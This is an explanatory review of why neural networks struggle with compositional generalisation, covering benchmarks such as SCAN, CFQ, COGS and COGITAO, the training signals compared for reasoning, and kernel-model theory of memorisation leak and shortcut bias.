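# Why neural networks fail to combine what they have learned, and whether they must be trained to reason

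## What is compositional generalisation, and what would it mean to train for reasoning?

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts after learning each part in training. A learner who can carry out the commands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should be able to carry out "jump twice" at the first attempt, because it already knows what "jump" means and what "twice" does to a verb. The example follows Lake and Baroni (2018), who in *Generalization without Systematicity* built a small language of navigation commands to test neural networks on this. They note that a person who learns the invented verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". Networks still do this unevenly. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, describe the ability as solving unseen problems by composing familiar ones. They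 consider current language models unreliable at it, even though these models solve some tasks beyond human ability.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) conclude that reasoning, meaning working out an answer through several dependent steps, does not emerge by itself and needs its own learning objective. Others hope that larger and more varied training data will be enough, or that rewarding only correct final answers will. Comparing these positions requires a definition of success and a clear idea of what a training signal scores.

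### Parts, combinations and a fair test

A part is a reusable piece such as a word, a fact, a rule or a skill, and a combination is one way of putting parts together. Papers often use the terms "atom" and "compound" instead. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates them with questions about films. Training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test then asks "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Each name, verb and question pattern occurs equally often in training and in the test, but neither test question occurs in training.

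A test of this kind is out of distribution, meaning that its examples come from a different distribution from the training data. An in-distribution test uses a random sample held out from the same data that the network trains on. A network can score highly on such a sample and still fail badly on other data. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, mentions vision models that struggle to recognise a horse unless it stands on grass, since horses in the training photographs mostly do. In a random sample of those photographs, most horses would also be on grass, so the test would hide the problem.

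The usual formal condition has two halves. With *A* for the parts and *C* for the combinations, Shahid and Rothe write it as

P(A | train) = P(A | test) and set(C | train) ∩ set(C | test) = ∅.

The parts are equally frequent in training and test, but no combination appears in both. The frequencies are matched because, if "jump" were rare in training and common in the test, a low score might only mean that the network had barely learned "jump".

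Real datasets meet this condition approximately, so Keysers and colleagues measure how closely. They define the divergence between the training and test sets as 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α), where p and q are the frequencies of each item in the two sets. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. They set α to 0.5 for parts and 0.1 for combinations. The lower value makes the measure depend mainly on whether a combination appears in training, and much less on how often. They then look for the split with the largest divergence between combinations, while keeping the divergence between parts to 0.02 at most. On their film questions, a random split scores 0.000 on both measures, and the hardest splits score 0.02 for parts and about 0.7 for combinations.

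A command can be new in its pairing of words, its length, or both. "Jump twice" is a new pairing, but no longer than what the learner has already done. "Jump twice and walk twice" may also be longer than anything in training. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses the established terms, systematicity for the ability to recombine and productivity for the ability to handle inputs of any length. The paper also revives a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system has weak systematicity if it can handle familiar words in new sentences as long as each word has held the same grammatical position somewhere in training. This is enough for a learner who has met "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" to handle "Mary loves John". Quasi-systematicity extends the same ability to sentences with embedded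 clauses. Strong systematicity covers words in positions they never held in training. "Jump twice" sits near the demanding end of the scale, because the learner has met "jump" only by itself.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, complain that the literature often conflates compositional generalisation with length generalisation. A system can have the combination rule exactly right and still often fail on long inputs. If it performs each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it completes a ten-step chain only about 60% of the time. People fail on long inputs too. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example of sentences with clauses nested deep inside one another, where some linguists blame human memory rather than grammar, and suggests that a similar excuse may apply to some failures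 of networks. *COGITAO* (2025), a testing framework built on transformations of objects in a grid, tests the two kinds of generalisation separately. Some of its tests use unseen pairs of transformations after training on other pairs, while another uses chains of three after training on single transformations and pairs.

A wholly new part poses a different problem. If nobody has shown the learner what "hop" means, no grasp of "twice" will supply the meaning of "hop twice". Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, make this precise with pictures of two simple shapes, each with its own position, size and colour. They treat the picture as a function

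f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

in which each φ draws one component from its properties z, and C puts the components together. A test is compositional only if every value that a component takes in the test also occurs for that component somewhere in training. They call this compositional support. It is looser than the condition on frequencies, since a single appearance is enough. Where a value is missing from the middle of the range, the network has to interpolate, and where it is missing from the end, to extrapolate. By this standard one of Shahid and Rothe's own tests is doubtful: the training puzzles have clues from the digits 0 to 4, and the test puzzles have clues from 5 to 9.

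### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its developers choose a training objective, a quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. This is usually a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct one. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many examples.

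Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer converts each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains that, for each position, the layer computes a query, which encodes the information that position needs, and a key, which encodes the information it can supply. The better a query matches a key, the more content passes between the two positions. The model learns during training which keys its queries should match.

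Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model to reproduce chosen example outputs. In reinforcement learning, which needs no example outputs, the model produces its own attempts, a checker gives each one a reward, and the algorithm makes the better-rewarded attempts more probable. An attempt usually includes a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), the intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer.

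### Six signals for one problem

Yuan, Chen and colleagues ask in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or only activates old ones. The formula in their title is a convenient example. Suppose g doubles a number, f adds three, and a model has practised each separately as a single-skill task. Computing f(g(5)) is a composed task because the model must apply one skill to the result of the other. Here g(5) is 10, so the answer is 13.

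An explicit reasoning objective is any training signal that scores the intermediate steps or their logical consistency, not only the result. Six such signals are in common use.

| Training signal | What it scores for f(g(5)) | Explicit reasoning objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only training | "13" against the correct answer, with no steps written | No |
| Next-token prediction on text with worked steps | Every token of "5 doubled is 10, and 10 plus 3 is 13", as ordinary text | Borderline |
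| Step supervision | "10" and "13", each against a correct value | Yes |
| Penalty for breaking logical rules | Whether the model's beliefs about g(5), f(10) and f(g(5)) fit together | Yes |
| Outcome reward | "13" alone, after steps of the model's own choosing | No |
| Training over many small composition problems | The answer to each problem, while f and g change from problem to problem | Usually no |

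Training a network only on final answers doesn't determine how it computes them. Suppose g doubles a number, f adds 3, and the network is trained on f(g(x)) for many values of x. It can learn the single function 2x + 3, which is correct for every x, without computing g(x) as an intermediate step. This is a shortcut, a rule that fits the training data but isn't the intended one. It doesn't help when a new problem applies a different function after g.

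Next-token prediction is harder to classify. If the text contains the worked solution, the loss scores "10", but in the same way as it scores the next word of a recipe, and a step is scored only if someone wrote it down. It therefore makes more sense to credit such steps to the data than to the objective. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula. It is step supervision when the text is a collection of correct worked solutions selected for their steps, and answer-only training when the text gives the answers alone.

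Gradient descent cannot work with a plain true or false, so to calculate a logical penalty, systems like Shahid and Rothe's give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In their version, "a and b" has the value max(0, a + b − 1). Suppose the network gives 0.9 to "g(5) is 10" and 0.8 to "f(10) is 13", so that both together get 0.7. These two statements imply that "f(g(5)) is 13", so if the network gives that only 0.2, it has broken the rule. The standard matching formula for "if a then b" is min(1, 1 − a + b), which yields 0.5, and the penalty is one minus that, also 0.5. Calculating the penalty doesn't require the correct answer. However, a network that gave 0 to every statement would satisfy the rule perfectly, so this kind of penalty needs correct answers alongside it. Shahid and Rothe's system also compares its tentative solution with the true one at every round of revision.

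Outcome reward depends only on the final answer, but it can still influence the steps a model takes to reach it. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains two problems so that the model must solve the first to get a number needed for the second, and describes the effect as "implicit process supervision". The first solution is not graded, but if it is wrong, the final answer will nearly always be wrong too, and the model will get no reward. This training does not count as an explicit reasoning objective, but its success would still be partly due to problems designed so that the final answer depends on the earlier steps.

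In metalearning, a model trains on many small composition problems whose parts change from one problem to the next. In one problem f adds three and g doubles; in the next, f subtracts one and g squares, and a few examples show the model what each does. Memorising the first problem's combined rule, 2x + 3, doesn't help with the second, so the model lowers its loss across problems by learning to work out the parts and combine them. In the usual form of the method, the loss still compares answers, so the pressure towards composition comes from the choice of problems. Russin and colleagues present findings which suggest that next-token prediction on a huge and varied corpus already acts as a kind of metalearning. If they are right, some of what looks like an effect of the objective is an effect of the data.

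### Four factors that change together

Four things affect whether a model passes a test of composition: the training objective, the architecture, the training data, and the amount of computation the model may perform before answering. Architecture here includes both the design of the network and any machinery around it. The training data matters particularly for its coverage, meaning which parts and combinations it contains and how often.

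Experiments often change several of these at once, and step supervision is the clearest example. A model that writes out "10" before "13" passes its input through the network again for every token it writes, so a long trace gives it far more computation than an immediate answer would. If it then beats a model trained only on answers, the cause may be the scored steps or the extra computation. Shahid and Rothe compare a baseline that produces its solution in a single step with a model that revises its solution repeatedly, so objective, architecture and computation all differ, though they mention only the objective in their conclusion.

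Zhang and colleagues show that models trained with the same objective can generalise differently depending on the harness, the program around a model that controls what text each call to it receives. They applied the same reinforcement-learning method to the same language model on the same short tasks, and varied the harness. The bare model often earned the higher reward in training. On tasks 2 to 64 times longer, it improved less than the same model inside a harness that wrote code to split the task and hand the pieces to fresh copies of the model, so that each copy saw a short, familiar problem. Differences in training data can also be mistaken for effects of the objective. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues on whether outcome reward teaches models to combine skills. In its experiments, the deciding factor was whether earlier fine-tuning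 had included some combined problems.

A clean test of whether reasoning needs its own training objective would keep the network, the problems and the length of the reasoning trace the same, and vary only whether training scores the intermediate steps.

### The argument of 1988 and its critics

The dispute began over architecture. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks of simple linked units could not be the right account of the mind. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". If people learned a language by memorising a phrase book, they could easily know one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that both sentences combine the same constituents in the same kind of structure, and that the thoughts behind them must have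 that structure too. Networks have no such constituents built in, they argued, so a network would have to learn each sentence separately. A network might still run a symbol-processing system, much as a chip runs a program, but then the symbols would explain the behaviour and the network would be a detail of implementation.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered with a construction that gives each role in a sentence a vector w and each word a vector v, and binds them by taking every product vᵢwⱼ. Adding John-as-lover to girl-as-beloved gives a pattern spread over all the units. This pattern differs from the one for the girl loving John, and a network can recover the constituents exactly as long as it is not overloaded. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that the 1988 argument would apply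 equally to networks that run symbol systems, which everyone agrees are systematic. He also trained a network on 75 of 125 sentences to turn active sentences into passive ones directly from distributed codes, and it converted all 50 of the others correctly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the split was random and the network that produced the codes had trained on every sentence, including those 50. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already made a harder demand in 1990, that connectionists explain why systematic minds are necessary, not just show that systematic networks are possible. Chalmers thought the demand misdirected, but he granted that a complete theory would have to explain how development leads reliably from reasonable starting conditions to the right kind of network, and that connectionists could not yet do so.

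## How badly do networks fail, and on which tests?

Language models trained with reinforcement learning now solve very hard multi-step problems in mathematics and programming, which they could hardly do without combining skills. But networks still fail to combine skills in some cases. Tests built since 2018 show fairly specifically where this happens in networks trained from scratch. It is less clear where large pretrained models fail, partly because some of these tests no longer measure what their designers intended.

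### SCAN

Chalmers split his 125 sentences at random, and Lake and Baroni showed how much the choice of split matters. Their test, SCAN, contains all 20,910 commands that a small grammar can generate from 13 words, each paired with the correct sequence of actions. The command "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times. They trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations. Each network read a command one word at a time, then wrote the actions one at a time.

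The best network trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on a random 4% was enough to get about 93% right. But random samples leave networks little to work out. Even a 2% sample contained every simple command that appeared in the test, whether alone or as half of a longer command. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this split tests only weak systematicity, the lowest level on Hadley's scale.

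For the length test, Lake and Baroni trained networks on all commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the others, which need 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%, and almost all the successes were on the shortest test sequences. Some of the errors came from ending the sequence at the wrong point. When they forced the networks to write sequences of the right length, the best network got 60.2% right overall, but only 22.8% of the 48-action commands.

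In the "jump" test from the opening example, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but every other verb both alone and in combinations. The best network then got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. In the same experiment with "turn left", the best network got 90.3% right. The scores differ because the action of turning left also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the network saw many examples of how it combines with other actions. The action of jumping occurred only in the answer to "jump". Adding 8 combined "jump" commands to the training set raised the best network's score to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%, though a learner that had the rule would have needed none. Even the successful networks made odd mistakes. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

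### CFQ and COGS

SCAN is tiny, so Keysers and colleagues built a larger test, CFQ, with 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. The network must turn each question into a database query. The researchers generated the questions from 443 rules, which count as the parts, and used their divergence measure to find the hardest splits.

Three network architectures, including a transformer, scored 97 to 99% on random splits. On the hardest splits they averaged 15 to 19%, even with about 96,000 training examples. Accuracy fell steadily as the combinations in the training and test sets diverged. This divergence predicted accuracy far better than the difference in length between training and test examples did (R² of 0.81 to 0.88, against 0.11 to 0.22). The most common mistake was to leave something out, as when the best network was asked about a "female Spanish film producer" and ignored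 "female". Keysers and colleagues also rebuilt SCAN with their method, and the transformer's accuracy fell from 100% on a random split to 1.1%.

In COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, a network must give the meaning of an English sentence in a logical notation. Besides an ordinary test set, COGS has a generalisation set that, according to Conklin, covers both words in new roles and new sentence structures, with changes such as passive to active. *CompoST* (2025), a later benchmark for language models, summarises the original finding as being that networks often failed when a sentence switched to a related construction, such as from "gave the book to Mary" to "gave Mary the book". But by 2022 researchers had found that careful tuning of plain networks nearly solves COGS, while CFQ remained much harder.

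### CTL++

*CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) uses no natural language. The test has eight symbols and a set of functions, each a table that pairs each input symbol with a different output symbol. The input "d a b 3" means apply b to 3, then a to the result, then d. The functions are split into two groups. In one version, the training chains alternate between the groups and the test chains stay inside one group. Another version does the reverse. Training also includes every function applied on its own.

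All three designs scored 100% on chains like those in training. On the held-out patterns, a transformer averaged 21% in the first version and 75% in the reverse one. A transformer variant that handles longer chains well did little better, with 34% and 75%. An older design, a recurrent network that reads the chain in both directions, scored 95% and 100%. In the reverse version, only a fifth of the transformer's 25 training runs passed 95%, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. Csordás and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the transformer variant. They found that a failed network had two internal codes for the same symbol, one for each group of functions, so a function in one group could not use the output of a function in the other.

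The researchers then varied how much the groups overlapped during training. Networks reached 100% only when the groups shared half of the 32 functions and each shared function appeared with 6 of the 8 symbols from both sides. The researchers consider this much coverage unrealistic for real tasks. They also warn that passing is not enough, because some networks that completely solve the older version of the test still fail elsewhere.

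### What pretrained models score on the older tests

*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reviews many methods that reach nearly perfect scores on SCAN and COGS. Most either generate extra training examples or change the architecture drastically, and nobody has shown that the new architectures scale to other tasks. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a system of this kind, which was trained on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN itself and gets 99.6% of all SCAN commands right. In the same study, ordinary transformers trained on SCAN failed on longer sequences and new sentence templates.

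Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two general-purpose language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), on each test's training split. The table compares the models' scores with the best ones from the original studies.

| Test | Best network trained from scratch | Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned |
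|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 20.8% | 11.9% | 18.4% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.3% | 69.0% | 78.1% |
| CFQ, average of the hardest splits | 18.9% | 81.1% | 78.7% |

Pretraining is associated with a very large improvement on CFQ and none on SCAN. The SCAN comparison slightly favours the older networks, because their scores of 20.8% and 90.3% are the best of 180 configurations, but a model with billions of parameters should do better even so. On COGS the fine-tuned models scored 81% and 82%. Fu and Liu don't make clear whether their 3,000 test sentences come from the generalisation set, so these scores are hard to compare with earlier ones.

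These models also answer without a reasoning trace, so their SCAN scores reflect very little computation before the answer. A model that worked through the command step by step might do much better. The same caution applies to scores on two-hop questions, which require a model to link two facts it has stored.

### COGITAO and other grid puzzles

Newer tests mostly use grid puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver transforms a small grid of coloured cells according to some rule. *COGITAO*, first released in September 2025, has 28 transformations, such as moving an object up one cell, rotating it or cropping its top edge. In a typical experiment, the training set covers moving up, rotating and mirroring, and every pair of these except one. The network is then tested on the missing pair. A label tells it which transformations to apply, so it doesn't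 have to guess the rule.

Four transformer designs, each with about 1 million parameters and 100,000 training examples, solved 17 to 81% of new grids when the pair of transformations had appeared in training, but 0.0 to 0.1% when it had not. After training on single transformations and pairs, they solved 4 to 8% of grids that required chains of three. The researchers picked the version of each network that did best on held-out combinations, which if anything helps the networks, so a poor choice of when to stop training does not explain these results.

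Redhardt and colleagues suggested in 2025 that larger models learn to compose, so the *COGITAO* team trained networks with 1 million, 5 million and 25 million parameters. The larger ones did no better out of distribution, and ten times as many examples didn't close the gap either. This is good evidence against simply scaling up models or data. But each experiment uses three transformations, so even a million examples show the network only about a dozen distinct sequences, on many different grids. The experiment did not vary the number of different combinations. In an easier version that used just movements up, down, left and right, networks showed some transfer, scoring between 30 and 51% on unseen pairs.

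In one run with a million examples, the network carried out a sequence from training instead of the one the label specified on 73% of the test puzzles. In other runs on the same puzzles, this happened between 0 and 17% of the time, so this substitution explains only some of the failures.

Small studies by other groups found similar results. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) trained a model on 1,260 grid pairs until it got over 99% of them right, but the model then solved none of the 20 test cases with unseen combinations. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), from October, tested small models on one-dimensional puzzles with ten held-out pairs of transformations. The models got 0.05% of the outputs exactly right when a label named the task, and 1% without one.

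*COGITAO* also tested large commercial models on its puzzles, with five worked examples in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, solved 39 of 50 puzzles when the examples included the pair of transformations it needed, and 14 of 50 when they didn't. OpenAI's o3 fell from 19 to 4. When the examples showed only pairs and no single transformations, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 50 and o3 solved none. Gemini 3 Pro did better on chains of three (24 of 50) than on new pairs, which is odd if the number of steps is what makes these puzzles hard. Each model had one attempt per puzzle, and stronger models have come out since, so these results suggest that a gap existed at the end of 2025 but don't show how large it is now.

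### When a score misleads

Experimenters can keep a combination out of the fine-tuning data, but not out of the text on which someone else pretrained the model. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage. It affects every test that holds out combinations from a pretrained model. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, think SCAN and COGS are especially poor choices because they were designed for networks trained from scratch and their simplified English is probably well represented in pretraining text. Leakage may account for part of the jump on CFQ, a dataset that has been public since 2019. It cannot have revealed the answers to the long SCAN commands, or the scores on them would be higher.

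Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by holding no examples out. They show the model all 16 examples of a rule that turns a four-letter string into a 4 × 4 grid, where each letter determines four cells, and ask for a program that reproduces the rule. They then measure the size of the table of correspondences the program relies on. A program that treats the letters separately needs a table of size 40, while one that lists the examples needs 320. The smaller table scores 100 and the larger scores 0, and each wrong output adds 20 to the table size.

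When each letter controlled one row of the grid, o3-mini scored 95.7 and Gemini 2.5 scored 92.9. When each letter controlled a column, they scored 27.3 and 30.4, and with randomly placed cells they scored 0.7 and 10.0. The composition was the same each time, and only the positions of the cells changed. With random cells, o3-mini's programs were almost always correct, but their tables averaged 318 in size, so they were close to plain lists. They would have passed a test that checked only outputs. However, the scores probably overstate the weakness, because a list satisfies a request for a program that reproduces the examples. The models are also from 2024 and 2025.

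Dhar and colleagues compare what models answer with what their internal activations contain. They ask, for example, whether a turncoat is a kind of coat, as a trenchcoat is. Llama 2 got 67% of such questions right with 7 billion parameters and 46% with 13 billion, so size did not reliably help. On two related tasks, simple classifiers trained on the activations distinguished valid from invalid inferences better than chance in all the model families. This doesn't prove that the models use the information when they answer, and these are small, older models. But it means that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model never learned the relation.

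Networks can also fail because of the form their answers must take. Nearly all these tests count an answer as right only if every symbol is right, and the answers can be long. In COGS, the notation for "A hedgehog ate the cake" numbers the hedgehog 1 and the cake 4, by their positions in the sentence, so a network could work out who ate what and still fail by writing 3 for 4. In *COGITAO*, some of the networks must also reproduce the padding around the grid. Keysers and colleagues avoided one such problem in CFQ by replacing long database codes with short placeholders, so that copying the codes would not affect the score.

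These failures don't seem to come mainly from slips in writing out the answer. On the long SCAN commands, Fu and Liu gave Llama a further round of training that rewarded correct parts and correct structure. Its outputs then included 98% of the required kinds of action and had the right pattern at 92% of positions, but only 23% were exactly right. If the errors were random slips, repeated attempts should often have produced a correct answer. Yet with ten attempts at each command, the model got at least one right on only 24%. It was failing on the same commands each time, which suggests there was something it hadn't learned. *COGITAO* reports a similar result. On unseen pairs, one network got over 90% of the cells right but no complete grid. That figure includes the empty background, and on the cells that belong to objects, the network got only 29 to 46% right.

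Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, studied test-time fine-tuning, in which a model trains briefly on the examples of each new puzzle before solving it. He found that the method succeeded on ARC mainly by bringing out knowledge the model already had, so higher scores from it don't necessarily show that the model has become better at recombining what it knows.

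In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) built a case in which a perfect score comes from something other than the intended features. Each of their ARC-like tasks has one object on a grid, with two possible shapes, two colours and two actions, which makes eight combinations. They trained on four of these and tested on the other four. In one set of tasks the action moves the object left or up, and in the other it rotates it by 90 or 180 degrees.

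On the moving tasks, one of Dimitriadis and Samothrakis's own networks reached 100% on all the held-out combinations in under ten rounds of training, while an ordinary transformer reached about 40% on the nearer ones and 0% on the furthest. The successful network's last layer could only produce an output by copying whole rows and columns of the input. This suits sliding an object across a grid but not turning one, and the same network showed no meaningful generalisation on the rotation tasks. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis traced each output cell to its input cell and found that the network was rearranging rows and columns of the whole canvas, with no separate treatment of the object. They had built this rule into the network, and success on the held-out combinations does not show whether a network discovered the rule or was given it.

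## Why does ordinary training leave the right combination rule unlearned?

Training data seldom determines the rule that produced it. Suppose a network has learned the right answers for a red circle, a red square and a blue circle. Many functions give those three answers but differ on the blue square. They all have the same training error, so the error alone cannot lead training to the intended function. Which function the network learns depends on its inductive bias, a tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. This bias results from the network's design, its starting weights and the way gradient descent changes them.

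*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of tasks in which a network can fit the training data in several ways. In one task, an agent must reach one of eight objects. The network receives the object's size, shape and colour, with two options for each, and a number that identifies the object. It can fit the training data by deriving the agent's turns from the three properties, from the identifying number or from a mixture. Only the link from properties to turns carries over to objects left out of training. If the network learned this link separately from everything else, three objects picked at random would be enough 57% of the time, and four 91% of the time. Learning from the identifying numbers takes all eight.

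Jarvis and colleagues proved that simplified networks, whose output is always a weighted sum of their inputs, do not learn the pure link from properties to turns in any task of the family, although it is available to them. Networks divided into modules did learn it, but only when the division matched the task's structure exactly. Changing the architecture was therefore enough here, provided the designer already knew that structure.

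### Adding up what the parts are worth

For one class of learners, the bias is known precisely. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied kernel models, which turn each input into a fixed list of features and train only the weights that add those features up into an answer. Very wide networks, and networks that start with large weights, behave roughly like this because their internal features hardly change during training. The output of a kernel model for an input x is a weighted sum over the training examples,

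f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where K measures how similar two inputs are and training sets the numbers aᵢ. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share. A red circle is then as similar to a red square as it is to a blue circle, and less similar to a blue square. They consider this the best case for composition, because the input keeps the parts cleanly separate.

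Now take an unseen pair, such as the blue square. Some training examples share its colour, some share its shape and some share neither, but none shares both. The sum therefore splits into a total for "blue", a total for "square" and a constant, which can be counted as part of either total. With z₁ and z₂ for the two parts, the prediction for any unseen pair must have the form

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

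A pair that did occur in training gets a third term, f₁₂(z₁, z₂), which belongs to that pair alone. This term lets the model fit any training data at all, but it contributes nothing to new pairs. For any number of parts, the general formula is

f(x) = Σ_J f_J(z_J),

where J runs over every part of the new input, and every group of its parts, that occurred together in at least one training example. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

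The table shows the results for three rules. The first number in each pair is 1 or 3, and the second is 2 or 5. The model trains on three pairs and must predict the answer for the fourth. In the most favourable case, shown here, it attaches no value to whole pairs, so it predicts the second trained answer plus the third minus the first.

| Rule | (1, 2) | (1, 5) | (3, 2) | Prediction for (3, 5) | Correct answer |
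|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Multiply the numbers | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Score 1 if the numbers belong together (1 with 2, 3 with 5), otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

The model fits the trained pairs in every row, but only addition carries over to the new one.

The last row is a small version of a task called transitive equivalence. Six items fall into two hidden groups, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and the model must judge whether two given items belong together. Having learned that A goes with B and B goes with C, it should accept A with C. If training leaves out the pairs A with C, D with F, A with F, and D with C, the model can get them right only if f₁(A) + f₂(C) and f₁(D) + f₂(F) are positive while f₁(A) + f₂(F) and f₁(D) + f₂(C) are negative. But the two positive sums contain the same four numbers as the two negative ones, so their totals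 are equal and cannot have opposite signs. No weights solve the task, however long the model trains on the other pairs. The model can solve a similar-looking task, ordering, where it must conclude from A > B and B > C that A > C, by giving each item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other.

People can find this kind of inference hard too. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which people learned the links A–B and B–C but remained poor at connecting A with C. Even in the paper's own simulations, where the relations do follow additive laws, networks made an inference only when the training facts expressed the law strongly enough. Adding facts that linked separate pieces of knowledge could make a missing inference possible.

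When an input has three parts, a kernel model can add up values for pairs it has seen, as well as for single parts. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's example, the input is a cue followed by two features, and the cue determines which feature decides the answer. The model can give each pairing of cue and feature a value, which is zero when the cue makes the feature irrelevant. It can then handle two features it has never seen together. But it cannot learn that two cues mean the same thing and transfer what it learned under one to the other, because that requires values for pairings of cue and feature it has not seen.

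### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

Even when an additive solution exists, training may find a different one. A kernel model that starts from zero weights ends up with the fit that has the smallest sum of squared weights. This favours spreading an answer over several features, because the squares of two weights of 0.5 add up to 0.5, while the square of a single weight of 1 is 1. If some features respond only to one particular pair, part of that pair's answer ends up in their weights. The features specific to an unseen pair have no trained weights, so that part of its answer is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

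They calculated the size of the leak for a model that adds two numbers between −4 and 4, after training on every pair that contains a 0. The model gets all the training pairs right. For every unseen pair, it gives the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is the number of values that training pairs with everything (here only 0, so p = 1), and S is the share of the representation that encodes each single part. If S is 0.5, nothing is left over for whole pairs, and m is 1. If S is 0.4, m is 0.67, and the model answers about 4.7 when asked for 4 + 3. Training on every pair that contains −4, 0 or 4 would raise m to 0.86. Depth makes the problem worse. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in networks with random weights and the common ReLU type of unit, the share that encodes the full combination approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. At that point the model is a lookup table.

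Shortcut bias appears in the task with a cue and two features, where the cue selects which feature determines the answer. Each feature has six values, three meaning "yes" and three meaning "no". In the hardest version, training leaves out every input whose first feature means "no" and whose second means "yes". In the remaining inputs, the correct answer is "yes" two thirds of the time when the cue selects the first feature, and "no" two thirds of the time when it selects the second. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training examples right from the cue alone and memorise the rest, but on the held-out inputs this shortcut always gives the wrong answer. The models Lippl and Stachenfeld tested scored either 100% or 0% on this version, depending on small choices such as the number of layers. A much wider range of models succeeded on a milder version that holds out fewer inputs, where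 the cue alone predicts only 9 in 16 of the training answers.

Real networks change their features during training, so the theory may not apply to them. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested it on three kinds of image network. They trained convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, on handwritten digits. They used small photographs to train residual networks, a deeper type of convolutional network, and vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. In the addition task, each category of picture stood for a number, and they reassigned the numbers at random for each of ten runs.

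All three kinds of network compressed their answers for unseen pairs towards zero, roughly in proportion to the true sum, as the formula implies. The compression was weaker when the convolutional networks had trained on more of the pairs. It was also weaker when the two pictures were further apart, which makes it harder for a filter to merge them into one feature, though this effect was slight in the vision transformers. On the task with the cue, the networks scored above chance on the two milder versions and below chance on the hardest one. The results agree with the formula only qualitatively. The convolutional networks were not kernel models, since their features changed substantially in training, and the other two kinds did not fit all of their training data.

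Networks that learn their own features can escape some of these limits. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks with one hidden layer on transitive equivalence, keeping the objective, architecture and data the same and varying only the size of the starting weights. With large starting weights, the features barely changed and the networks failed on unseen pairs, while networks with very small starting weights generalised correctly. Training from small weights tends to produce solutions that use few hidden units. A single unit that responds to A, B and C alike reduces the number needed, because it can accept both A with B and B with C, and it then also accepts A with C.

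Networks that learn their own features avoid only some of the failures of kernel models. A convolutional network that saw pairs of handwritten digits learned some transitive equivalence when the digits stood apart, and none when they overlapped. On addition, networks that learned their features generalised perfectly after training on all pairs that contained −4 or 4, but still compressed their answers after training only on pairs that contained 0. On the hardest version of the task with the cue, they relied on the cue and failed, as the kernel models did. They succeeded when fewer inputs were held out of training, so in that case wider coverage of the data was enough.

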